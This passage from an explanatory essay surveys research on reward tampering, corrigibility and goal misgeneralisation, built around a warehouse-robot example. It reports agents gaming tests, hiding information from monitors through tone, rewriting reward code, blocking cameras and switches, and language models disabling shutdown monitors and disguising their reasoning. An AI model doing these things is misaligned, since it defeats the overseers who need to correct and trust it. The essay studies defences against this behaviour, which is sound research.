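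The planner can instead predict its future as if it would always choose by today's settings. It then expects 30 from the next shift whether or not the designers change the reward, so it gains nothing by interfering. In the grid world, this planner walks past the user as usual, receives the correction and collects diamonds. But it has no reason to protect the reward program from accidents, and it predicts its own behaviour wrongly whenever the settings change. Everitt and colleagues suggest that some common learning algorithms may already behave in one of these two ways. Q-learning, which values each action as if the best available action will follow, may ignore future changes. Some versions of SARSA, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next, may take them into account.

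Both versions assume that the reward program affects the world only through the robot's actions. If other robots could read the program and gave way to robots with cooperative settings, the robot would have a reason, unrelated to its score, to edit the program.

### Protecting the inputs and the feedback

Current-reward planning doesn't stop plan C, since today's program also rewards readings from a scanner that the robot has moved. Everitt and colleagues consider calculating the reward from the planner's own beliefs about the world instead of from a sensor. The robot's world model has to keep track of where the parcels are, because otherwise it couldn't plan. If the reward program counts the parcels that the world model places on the packing table, a repeat scan earns nothing. The four plans then score as follows:

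| Plan | Reward received | Judged by today's program | Today's program applied to beliefs | Intended value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 30 | −70 |
| C | 50 | 50 | −20 | −20 |
| D | 80 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

Each change removes one kind of tampering. With both in place, the robot chooses plan B, the worst plan for the designers, because the protected reward still doesn't include the crates.

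Basing rewards on beliefs also requires a program that can interpret the beliefs. A world model might represent 90 per cent confidence that a parcel has arrived as (0.9, 0.1), but as (0.1, 0.9) after more training. A reward program written for the earlier version would reward the opposite behaviour. The robot must also sometimes observe whether a parcel has arrived, or nothing in its training will make its beliefs track arrivals.

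If supervisors train the reward program by rating the robot's work, the robot may also gain by influencing the supervisors. One proposal is to have it maximise the reward function the supervisors would have settled on if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy, such as staying parked and answering questions. Nothing the robot actually does can change that function. But the robot may ignore a real correction that the supervisors would not have made under that policy. It also has a reason to find out what they would have wanted, and Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might forcibly interrogate people to do so.

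### Deciding which experience to learn from

These proposals describe idealised planners. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turns the idea of judging by current values into a training method, MCVL, that works with standard algorithms. MCVL determines whether an agent should learn from each new piece of experience.

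Suppose the robot has learned only from honest shifts, and a parcel accidentally passes the scanner twice. Its learned reward model predicted −1 for that step, but it received 9. The mismatch triggers a check:

1. MCVL makes two copies of the agent. It trains one with the new experience and the other without it, for the same number of steps.
2. It runs both resulting policies through a model of the environment, or the environment itself.
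3. It scores both with the agent's current reward model and value function, which it holds fixed during the comparison.
4. It keeps the new experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well.

Here the copy that learned from the double scan rescans parcels all shift. If the current reward model predicts −1 for each of those steps, this copy scores −20. The other copy delivers parcels and scores 10, so MCVL discards the experience. The comparison works because the copies train long enough to change their behaviour. When the researchers compared policies before and after a single update, the method did not reliably prevent hacking, because by the time the policy changed, the reward model and value function already favoured the new behaviour.

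They tested MCVL in four grid worlds and on three simulated robots, with ten runs of each. In all seven tasks it performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, which MCVL never received. Ordinary learners hacked their rewards. For comparison, the researchers also tried something much simpler, which was to freeze the reward model after the initial honest training and let the agent keep learning from that:

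| Task | Flaw in the reward | Did a frozen reward model match the true reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Box moving | Pressing a certain cell earns 5 points, but doing so repeatedly moves the box the wrong way | Yes |
| Absent supervisor | A short cut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present | No |
| Tomato watering | A bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato | No |
| Rocks and diamonds | A switch makes rocks appear to earn 10 points each | Yes |
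| Robot arm | Holding the arm in one small region for 15 steps earns 50 points | Yes |
| Four-legged robot | Hitting the ground hard at speed earns a bonus | Yes |
| Running robot | Running fast with the front end low earns a bonus | Yes |

The simpler method was enough in five tasks. The tomato task isn't a fair comparison, because in that task MCVL also used a model of the environment that the bucket couldn't distort. The clearest evidence for the extra check is therefore the absent supervisor task, where nine of the ten runs without the check did worse than the worst run trained on the true reward. Opryshko and colleagues expect the check to matter more when the initial data is too limited to teach the agent what the designers want.

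MCVL also did well in settings where limits on state visits work poorly. The researchers calculated whether a limit of any strength would favour the policy trained on the true reward over both the hacking policy and the cautious starting policy. In three of the four grid worlds, no strength did so in any run for one way of turning the learned values into policies.

The method needs some initial experience without hacking. In the box task, a few hundred training steps were enough, but with none, MCVL hacked its reward as much as an ordinary learner. On the simulated robots, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. The paper also proves that if the agent's estimates are always within ε of the true return, then accepting a piece of experience leaves the forecast policy at most 2ε worse than rejecting it would. The proof doesn't bound the combined effect of the many such decisions an agent makes.

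Plan B would pass the check. Each delivery through the short cut earns the reward the robot expects, so nothing triggers a comparison. If a comparison did take place, plan B would score 30 against 10. Opryshko and colleagues give the boat-racing game as a similar case. If the reward model has already learned that hitting targets is valuable, MCVL won't reject a policy that circles the lagoon.

### Approval for a different action

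Another way to protect feedback is to have a supervisor rate an action the agent didn't take. Jonathan Uesato and colleagues described this method, *decoupled approval*, in 2020. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and learns from the supervisor's rating of the other.

Suppose the robot chooses between working and tampering with equal probability. The supervisor rates working 1 and tampering 0, but if the robot tampers, every rating it receives in that step becomes 10. With ordinary feedback, tampering gets 10 and working gets 1, so the robot learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, half the ratings of each action arrive while the robot is tampering:

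- working averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5
- tampering averages 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5

Tampering raises both averages, and working stays ahead, so the robot learns to work.

This fails if the robot can corrupt ratings selectively. If tampering changes the ratings to 10 for tampering and 0 for working, the average becomes 5 for tampering and 0.5 for working, and the robot learns to tamper. It also fails if the corruption is permanent, because every later rating would be 10 and the robot would learn nothing from them. The supervisor also has to judge each action without seeing its results.

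### Shortening the horizon

A short planning horizon removes the incentive for tampering that raises reward only after many steps. Plan C beats plan B only from 14 steps on, and plan D yields no reward until step 20, so a 9-step horizon rules out both C and D but not B.

The designers also have to shorten the value function's horizon, or its estimates will include the later rewards again. But the horizon must be at least 4 steps, because the quickest delivery takes that long. With a horizon of 3, the robot's planning would count only penalties, so it would have no incentive to fetch a parcel.

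Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, deal with this by getting the foresight from somewhere else. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the researchers developed it at Google DeepMind. An ordinary agent chooses an action for its immediate reward plus all the rewards it expects later. A MONA agent maximises

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

for one step at a time. The approval is an overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be in the long run. The overseer must not wait to see what the action leads to.

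Suppose the supervisor adds half a point to every step that seems to help with deliveries. An ordinary planner would still choose plan C, because the bonus raises plan B's return to 40 at most, while plan C earns 50 without any approval. For a MONA robot, the later scans don't count. Pushing the scanner looks pointless to the supervisor, so the robot does better at that step by walking towards a parcel. This works even if the supervisor doesn't know that moving the scanner is a trick, as long as they see no reason to approve of it.

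MONA can do better than imitation. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the reward an expert would go on to earn after each action, a MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. If the approval equals what the best possible policy would go on to earn, the agent is optimal.

### How MONA performed

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments where tampering or evasion takes more than one step. In each comparison, the two methods received the same rewards and differed only in their horizon.

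In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent often wrote the same trivial test ten times. When a problem asked for a program to sort a list, for example, it tested only a list that was already in order, then submitted code that returned the list unchanged, while the MONA agent's code sorted the list. The ordinary agent's measured reward was higher than the MONA agent's, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests. Each method had ten training runs. The MONA agents also tried multi-step hacks during theirs, but did not learn to repeat them.

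The second environment involved simulated loan applications. The model first summarised an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while comparing income with expenses did so only 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

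The ordinary agent scored well above 0.4, although a monitor that penalised references to nationality found almost none. It had learned to write more negative summaries for English applicants than for Welsh ones with identical finances. Changing only the nationality on an application changed the agent's decisions. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference to its decisions.

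The monitor had less influence than one might expect. In one experiment the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary agent still hid the information in its tone. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training. The experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning can teach a model to communicate covertly with itself, but not that the penalty caused it to do so.

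The third was a grid world where an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. The researchers could vary the horizon in this environment, and longer horizons made blocking the camera more common. When they added errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but in most cases a range of horizons still let it perform well without hacking. MONA training also stopped an agent that had always blocked the camera from doing so.

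### What MONA gives up

A MONA agent learns only strategies whose steps make sense to the overseer, which excludes effective plans that no person would understand in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that the Go program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which top players thought was a mistake until later in the game. An overseer would probably not have approved the move, so a MONA agent would have had great difficulty learning it. Because of this limitation, the researchers advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring instead. They intended MONA for agents whose plans people can no longer check.

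MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Designers can make steps smaller so that an overseer can judge each one, but this leaves more of the planning to the overseer. The agent still has an incentive to make each action look good. In the warehouse, a supervisor who has forgotten about the crates will approve of the short cut.

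Keeping outcomes out of the approval may be the hardest part, because outcomes make approval accurate. In the loan task, the researchers tried basing approval on the decisions of a separate, frozen copy of the model that read each summary. This removed any reward for the agent to cooperate with its own later decisions, but the agent learned to influence the frozen copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again. In the extreme case, an overseer who waits for the final result and rewards each step accordingly is doing ordinary reinforcement learning.

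Cohen and other colleagues had earlier proposed a different short-sighted agent, Boxed Myopic AI. It plans freely within one episode and ignores everything after it. A person sits in a sealed room with the agent, asks it questions and rewards its answers. The episode ends if anything threatens the seal, so the agent gains nothing within the episode by influencing the outside world. A person also explores on the agent's behalf, because a curious agent might test dangerous theories about its reward.

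The boxed agent can make longer plans than a MONA agent because it counts every reward in the episode and doesn't need approval for each step. But it depends on physical security, and it could still try to manipulate the person in the room. It is also limited to questions whose answers the person or an automatic check can evaluate during the episode. It could propose a protein design, for example, but it couldn't do a warehouse robot's job of delivering parcels, which requires affecting the world outside the box.

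### Tampering by language models

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues showed that language models can learn to tamper with a reward function without practising it. They trained models on a series of tasks that allowed increasingly serious cheating, beginning with telling users what they wanted to hear, and then gave the models access to the code that calculated their reward. In well under 1 per cent of attempts, models trained on the whole series rewrote that code to increase their reward. The setting was artificial and the models are now old, but the result suggested that small, tolerated forms of reward hacking could lead to worse ones.

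By 2026, agents can do much more if they gain access to the systems that compute their scores. The OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment was looking for an answer key, not changing its reward, but it had the skills needed for tampering. Whether an agent wants reward for its own sake is a separate question, which Anthropic has studied by deliberately training a model that does.

The published tests of these remedies used much simpler tasks than such agents handle. The language models in the MONA experiments took two steps per task, and MCVL's most complex tasks involved simulated robots. In practice, developers rely more on keeping the tests and reward code where the agent can't change them, and on monitoring what it does.

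Monitoring can backfire if developers also train the agent to avoid being caught. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the behaviour that survives is what the monitor can't detect. They imagine an agent that earns money by sending malicious software and learns to compress the code so that a malware scanner misses it. Keeping the reward code out of reach doesn't have this drawback, but it is easier with a robot than with a software agent. The warehouse designers can bolt down the scanner and lock the office, but an agent that maintains a company's computers may need access to the machines that calculate its reward.

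## Leaving the reward open to correction

Protecting the warehouse robot's reward program and inputs doesn't stop it from choosing plan B, because the reward still omits the crates. Somebody has to correct the reward, preferably before the robot enters the short cut, and the robot has to allow the correction.

An ordinary planner treats the written reward as the goal. Some researchers would prefer a planner that treats the reward as evidence about the goal, because the people who wrote it had particular situations in mind and may have forgotten something. Such a planner is uncertain about what to maximise, which can give it a reason to ask questions and to stop when people object.

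### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, turned this idea into a calculation. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the setting they have in mind. Let r* be the intended reward, r̃ the written one and M the training setting. The probability that a designer writes r̃ is then

P(r̃ | r*, M) ∝ exp(β × V)

where V is the average return, scored by r*, of the behaviour that r̃ produces in M. The number β measures the designers' skill. At zero they write rewards at random, and as β grows they almost always write the best one available.

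The robot knows r̃ and has to infer r*, so it applies Bayes' rule:

P(r* | r̃, M) ∝ P(r̃ | r*, M) × P(r*)

Here P(r*) is how likely the robot thought each candidate reward was beforehand.

Suppose the designers have locked the scanner in place, which rules out plan C, and the robot considers two candidates. Either the crates don't matter, or they are worth 20 each, which it thinks 10 per cent likely. The designers could have written a reward with or without a penalty of 20 per crate, and they wrote the one without. With β at 0.1, the meaning of this omission depends on where the crates stood at the time:

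| Training warehouse | Chance of omitting the penalty if crates don't matter | Chance of omitting it if they do | Robot's new estimate that crates matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short cut empty | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Crates in the short cut | 88% | 0.03% | 0.004% |

In the empty warehouse, both rewards lead to plan B and 30 points, so the designers had no reason to prefer either, and the missing penalty is no evidence of whether they cared about the crates. If the crates had been in the way, designers who cared about them would have lost 80 points by leaving out the penalty, and would almost certainly have noticed. An ordinary planner behaves as if the designers would have noticed every omission.

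Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot handle its uncertainty by choosing the plan whose worst case across the likely candidate rewards is best. Plan B's worst case is −70 and plan A's is 10, so the robot chooses plan A, the safe route. Averaging over the candidates isn't enough, because it gives the same behaviour as a single reward with a penalty of 2 per crate, under which plan B still scores higher.

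"Inverse Reward Design" tested a cautious robot in Lavaland, a grid where the robot has to reach a target and should prefer dirt to grass. The training map contained no lava, and the designer's reward omitted it. On test maps that were 5 per cent lava, a planner that optimised the reward as written would drive through the lava. The cautious robot reliably avoided it when each kind of terrain had a separate indicator. It also did well with 50 raw measurements per square and no lava indicator. It did worse when a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and targets labelled the squares first, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

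Worst-case planning depends on where each candidate reward sets its zero point. Only differences between rewards affect an ordinary planner, but adding a constant to one candidate can change which case is worst. In the Lavaland tests, the best results came from giving typical training behaviour a score of zero under every candidate. The robot also avoids anything unfamiliar, so it would avoid a pot of gold as carefully as lava.

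### When to ask

A robot that can ask its supervisor questions can avoid both recklessness and excessive caution. Suppose asking whether the crates matter reduces the reward by 2 points, and the robot then follows the better plan. If p is the chance that they matter, plan B is worth 30 − 100p on average, and asking is worth 30(1 − p) + 10p − 2 = 28 − 20p.

| Chance that crates matter | Plan B | Plan A | Ask first |
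|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29 | 10 | 27.8 |
| 10% | 20 | 10 | 26 |
| 30% | 0 | 10 | 22 |
| 95% | −65 | 10 | 9 |

Asking gives the best average result when the chance is between 2.5 and 90 per cent. A worst-case planner would never ask, because its worst result after asking is 10 − 2 = 8, and plan A guarantees 10. A planner that maximises the average asks in that range, but at 1 per cent it takes plan B and accepts a small risk of losing 70 points.

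Designers can also answer questions before the robot starts work. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) has them compare possible rewards, and chooses the comparisons that should reveal most about the intended one. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, and the method treats them all as evidence about one intended reward. The warehouse designers might never think of crates while writing a general reward, but they probably would if one environment had a blocked aisle.

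### The off-switch game

The same reasoning can give a robot an incentive to leave its off switch alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that tries to maximise a person's utility but is unsure what an action is worth to that person. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a score of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch the robot off.

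Suppose the warehouse robot proposes plan B before the shift, and the supervisor knows whether the crates matter. If there is a 10 per cent chance that they do, acting at once is worth 20 points on average. If the robot waits, the supervisor allows the plan in the 90 per cent of cases where it is worth 30 and stops it otherwise, so waiting is worth 27. The robot therefore loses 7 points on average by disabling the switch.

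In general, if U is the unknown value of the action, and the person allows it exactly when U is positive, waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0). This is at least the value of acting or switching off, and strictly more whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The robot accepts shutdown because the person's decision is evidence about U. If the switch went off at random, the robot would gain nothing by leaving it connected.

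The result depends on three conditions, one of which is that the robot is uncertain whether the crates matter. If it is sure they don't, waiting and acting are both worth 30, and the slightest risk of a mistaken shutdown makes disabling the switch worthwhile.

The person must also be competent enough. If the supervisor makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 27 − 34e, and the robot prefers to wait only if e is below about 21 per cent. When the robot thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that the crates matter, the limit drops to 2.3 per cent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger a big red button. For normally distributed beliefs with mean μ and variance σ², they show that the robot gains from waiting

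σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

where π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and P(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. A more uncertain robot and a more discerning person both increase the gain.

Finally, the robot's candidate rewards have to include what people care about. If it knows that people may care about noise or electricity but has no candidate in which they care about crates, it may wait for approval of loud plans and still disable the switch before taking the short cut. Evidence can't raise the probability of a reward that the robot never considered. *Inverse Reward Design* has the same weakness and can't be expected to work unless one of its candidates is close to the intended reward.

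Language models may help because they contain information about many things that people care about. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses one to help robots generalise rewards learned from demonstrations. A robot that watches people keep a coffee cup away from a laptop may learn to avoid laptops, when the point was to keep liquids away from electronics. GIFT prompts a language model to infer the broader intention and uses the answer to match new objects to those in the demonstrations. In four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects, this worked better than matching objects by appearance or by the similarity of their names.

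### Assistance games

The off-switch game has one decision and one source of information. An *assistance game* extends it to a whole task. A person and an assistant act in the same environment, and both try to maximise the expected sum of one shared reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state s, their actions a_H and a_R, and a goal θ that only the person knows. The assistant has to infer θ from what the person does, including any requests and corrections they make.

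Solving such a game is hard because the assistant must plan for many possible goals and predict how a person will respond. Earlier work used fewer than 20 goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In it, an assistant that can't see the plans helps a player build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft. Each correct change to a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect change loses 1.

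A standard reinforcement learning algorithm mostly learned to do nothing, because early in training its guesses were usually wrong and lost it points. AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from acting on it. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and the assistant then searches through possible actions much as AlphaZero does.

The researchers also needed a simulated person to train with. Models that pursued the goal as efficiently as possible built much faster than real people and predicted their actions badly. Models that only imitated people's recorded actions built too slowly. A combination of imitation and planning came closest to human performance.

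With this simulated player, the AssistanceZero assistant built about 26 per cent of each house and reduced the player's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built about 3 per cent and reduced the player's actions by only four. Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. When a player removed one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the others.

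These results show that an assistant can learn from corrections in a fairly complicated task, but the researchers measured helpfulness and didn't test whether the assistant would accept shutdown. One reward they tried suggests how easily an assistant could come to resist human control. To help the standard algorithm, they rewarded the assistant only for its own actions, which they warn could give it a reason to stop the person from acting so that it could do the work itself.

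Laidlaw and colleagues suggest also treating conversations with language models as assistance games. One model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant completed it. An assistant that merely convinced the user it had succeeded would score badly, and one that was unsure of the task would benefit from asking the user about it.

### When an agent steers what it learns

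An agent that learns its reward while it works may prefer learning one reward to learning another. Suppose the day supervisor always says that crates don't matter and the night supervisor always says that they do. If the robot adopts whatever answer it receives as its reward, asking the day supervisor is worth 30 − 2 = 28 and asking the night supervisor is worth 8, so it waits for the day shift. A robot that treated the answer as evidence of whether crates matter would gain nothing by waiting, because it already knew what the day supervisor would say.

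Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, define two properties that would prevent such behaviour. A learning process is *unriggable* if the reward the agent expects to end up with, averaged over what may happen, is the same whatever policy it follows. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward depends only on facts about the world, which the agent can discover but not choose:

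P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

Here h is everything the agent has done and seen, and μ is a possible world.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable one can still go wrong. In the paper's example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it is rewarded for losing instead. Whether or not it does, it has an even chance of being rewarded for a white win or a black win, so the expected reward function is the same. The agent reverses the rule because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

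Armstrong and colleagues also ran experiments in which an agent could learn whether to become a banker, worth 10, or a doctor, worth 1, by asking a parent. Each step reduced its reward by 0.1. In one experiment, the agent already knew that its mother would say "banker". Going straight to the money would have earned it 9.9, but its learning rule required an actual answer, so it asked her first and earned 9.5. In another, both parents would have said "doctor". The agent avoided them and went for the money, because without an answer it gave the two careers equal weight. It expected 4.9 but earned −0.1 under the correct reward, which was the one for becoming a doctor.

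The paper proves that, for any riggable process, some relabelling of the rewards will make an agent choose a policy that is certain to be worse than another under every reward it might learn. It also shows that designers can make any process uninfluenceable by using the reward that supervisors would have settled on under a fixed policy, as in the earlier proposal for protecting feedback.

### Rewards that adapt to their users

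David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard reinforcement learning textbook, propose rewards that keep changing. Their 2025 essay *The Era of Experience* predicts that agents will learn mainly from long streams of their own experience. TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025) describes how such an agent would build its reward from things it can measure, such as costs, exam results or health data, and adapt it in response to users. A fitness assistant might start by rewarding exercise, then give more weight to sleep when its user complains of being tired. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* reports that Silver and Sutton expect adaptable rewards to help with safety, and that slow real-world steps such as medical trials would limit how fast things could go wrong.

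Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful AI may take this form but disagrees that anyone knows how to make it safe. Feedback only helps to choose among the available rewards, and he argues that all of them would lead a sufficiently capable agent to behave badly.

The warehouse example shows this problem on a small scale. Suppose users can adjust the robot's reward for each scan and its penalty for each step, but nothing measures crates. Every plan takes 20 steps, so any positive reward for scans ranks plan B above plan A. A scan reward of zero or less gives the robot no incentive to deliver anything. Feedback therefore cannot produce a setting that makes plan A best.

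Users could ask for a crate counter, and Silver and Sutton can reasonably say that an adaptive system should be able to add one. But Byrnes's claim is broader than this example. He doubts that any reward based on outside behaviour would be enough, and thinks a safe one may have to take account of what goes on inside the agent. He also points out that an agent judges a plan by its learned value function before any reward arrives, so a correction would come too late if the plan is to copy itself out of its developers' control.

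In the discussion of his essay, Byrnes says he expects ordinary debugging to keep working for models like those of early 2025. His argument is about agents that learn continuously and get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning. No one has proved that every available reward is bad for such agents, but Silver and Sutton's proposal doesn't show that a good one is available either. Their proposal also needs protection from riggable learning.

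### When the agent has learned all it can

Uncertainty tends to shrink as an agent learns. The warehouse robot stops asking when the chance that crates matter falls below 2.5 per cent. Its reason to leave the switch alone also weakens, and disappears if the supervisor's decision is no longer informative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that an agent with other sources of information may disable the switch early, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide for itself.

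A supporter can reply that this is harmless if the agent has learned correctly, since it will do what people want anyway. People may also know facts that the agent doesn't. A robot that knows exactly what a crate is worth may not know that somebody is standing behind it, so the robot still has a reason to stop when the supervisor reaches for the switch.

This is a good answer only if the agent has the right candidates. A robot that has never considered crates can learn all it can and still end up confident and wrong. It will then interpret the supervisor's attempts to stop plan B as mistakes, even though this is when stopping matters most.

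Designers could prevent this by keeping the robot permanently unsure, but that would make it much less useful. If they made it 95 per cent sure that crates matter when the right figure was 10 per cent, it would take plan A without asking and earn 10 a shift instead of 26. In simulations of the off-switch game, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and exaggerating the uncertainty reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from.

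Uncertainty about the reward gives an agent good reason to consult people, but it doesn't guarantee that they can switch the agent off. Other researchers have therefore looked for goals under which an agent would allow shutdown even when it is sure that shutdown is a mistake.

### Planning as if the switch did nothing

Suppose a supervisor will switch the robot off after step 10 of plan B. By then the robot will have made two scans and earned 20 − 10 = 10. If it first spends 4 steps blocking the switch, it can make four deliveries and earn 40 − 20 = 20. An ordinary planner that predicts the shutdown will therefore block the switch.

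In Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), the agent chooses its actions using a deliberately inaccurate model of the world. The real robot has a working stop button, but in the model, pressing the button has no effect. Plan B therefore earns the full reward of 30 in the model, while blocking the button first earns only 20. So the robot goes ahead without blocking the button, and it stops when the supervisor presses it.

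Holtman applies the same method to a terminal through which people can update the reward. An ordinary agent that makes paperclips could type in a reward function that returns 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, so fighting over the terminal would be worthwhile even with a 1 per cent chance of winning. The safer version plans as if the current reward will never change, like the current-reward planner in the grid of rocks and diamonds.

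An agent might still work out that it could make more paperclips by threatening people, and that its threats would work better if nobody could reach the button. In its model, the button does nothing, but people still behave as if it works. Holtman suggests adding a time limit and an automatic stop if the agent's expected reward becomes suspiciously high, and he concludes that no single mechanism can remove all the risk.

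### Rewriting a goal to permit shutdown

Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Soares and colleagues, who introduced the term in 2015, also wanted the agent not to cause its own shutdown, to pass corrigibility on to any agents it builds, and otherwise to do its job well. It is hard to design a simple reward that achieves all of this. An agent penalised for resisting shutdown may prevent people from requesting it, and an agent rewarded for shutting down may provoke people into making the request.

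Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, offers a way to convert nearly any goal into a corrigible one. The designers first let the agent refuse a correction at no cost, so that it has no need to spend effort on preventing one. They then estimate how much each action would earn under the original goal if the agent refused all corrections. Finally, they pay the agent this estimate as soon as it chooses the action, whether or not it refuses, plus a small bonus δ for accepting:

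R_C(s, a) = Q(s, a with refusal) + δ if the agent accepts corrections

The agent maximises this reward for one step at a time. Its foresight comes from the estimate Q, much as a MONA agent's comes from an overseer's approval. If δ is 1, the robot's options become:

| What the robot does | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plan B, accepting shutdown | 10 | 31 |
| Plan B, refusing shutdown | 30 | 30 |
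| Blocks the switch, then plan B, accepting shutdown | 20 | 21 |

The robot now follows plan B and stops when told. It receives the bonus for being willing to stop, whether or not anyone asks, so it has no reason to provoke a shutdown. Hudson proves that the transformed goal leads to the same actions as the original until a correction arrives, except for actions that resist correction. Hudson also proves that no other corrigible goal does better by the original's standards. An extension covers agents that the first agent builds, but it requires a list of the actions that would create an incorrigible agent.

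The transformation has no effect when the agent can prevent corrections without losing reward, so designers have to make tampering reduce its reward at least slightly. The agent must also learn what would happen if it refused a correction, so Hudson's training method blocks some corrections early on. This is safe only while the agent is too weak to do much damage. Thornley instead proposes that agents compare only plans of the same length, so that they don't give up reward to extend their own operation. Hudson objects that this can reduce performance and doesn't fully ensure corrigibility.

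In a grid world where an agent had to pass a tile that might trigger shutdown, the transformed agent usually behaved as intended. A standard agent almost never did, even when Hudson added a bonus for accepting updates or forced it to accept them. In a second grid world, designed to test whether an agent would accept a new goal, a large bonus for accepting updates worked nearly as well as the transformation.

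Hudson also tried the idea on three language models, including Kimi-K2.5, by describing the transformed goal in their instructions. The models had to pass programming tests that were impossible without cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When the models knew that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73 per cent of the time. With the transformed goal, this fell to 1 per cent, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17 to 0.1 per cent. They still tried to cheat in about 92 per cent of cases.

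That is the intended result, since the method changes only how an agent responds to correction. The experiment shows that models can follow such a goal when given a description of it, but training it into them may be harder. People also have to notice the problem in time, because even a perfectly corrigible robot following plan B has already broken at least two crates by step 10.

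## Finding out what the agent has learned to pursue

Hudson's language models accepted shutdown because their instructions described a goal that favoured it. Training can't give an agent such a description. It strengthens whatever the agent did before a reward, and several aims may lead to the same rewarded behaviour. Even with a good reward, designers need to find out which of these aims their agent learned.

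### When a good reward teaches the wrong aim

Suppose the warehouse designers have a perfect reward, which counts real deliveries, time and broken crates. Throughout training, the packing table stood at the north end of the building. They then move it to the south end. The robot is holding a parcel halfway between the two places, 8 steps from each.

The robot looks 6 steps ahead, so it compares a plan to go north with a plan to go south. Each plan loses 6 points and ends 2 steps short of its destination. The value function was trained when the table was in the north, so it assigns a value of 10 − 2 = 8 to the end of the northern plan and 0 to the end of the southern one. The totals are 2 for north and −6 for south, so the robot carries its parcel north, where there is no longer a table.

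The reward function works correctly here, but it runs only after the robot has acted. The robot chose its plan using the value function, which matched the reward only in the warehouse where it had trained. An agent that acts without searching has the same problem, because its policy consists of habits that earned reward in training.

This is goal misgeneralisation. The robot can still drive, grip parcels and avoid crates, but it uses these skills to pursue the wrong aim. In the best-known early demonstration, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent kept jumping over obstacles on its way to the right and often passed the coin without collecting it. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training, so the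 reward did not favour the intended aim.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied such failures on a much larger scale. They trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of one or more tasks and tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. Salient features largely determined how the agents generalised. A bright sign on the north wall could therefore influence the robot's behaviour more than the table beneath it.

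The usual remedy is to vary the training environment. If the table stands in a different place each week, going north stops earning reward and the robot has to learn about tables. But the process that calculates the reward is present whenever an agent earns reward. Moving the table will never separate "deliver parcels" from "do whatever scores well", because the same program scores every delivery.

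### Does reward become the goal?

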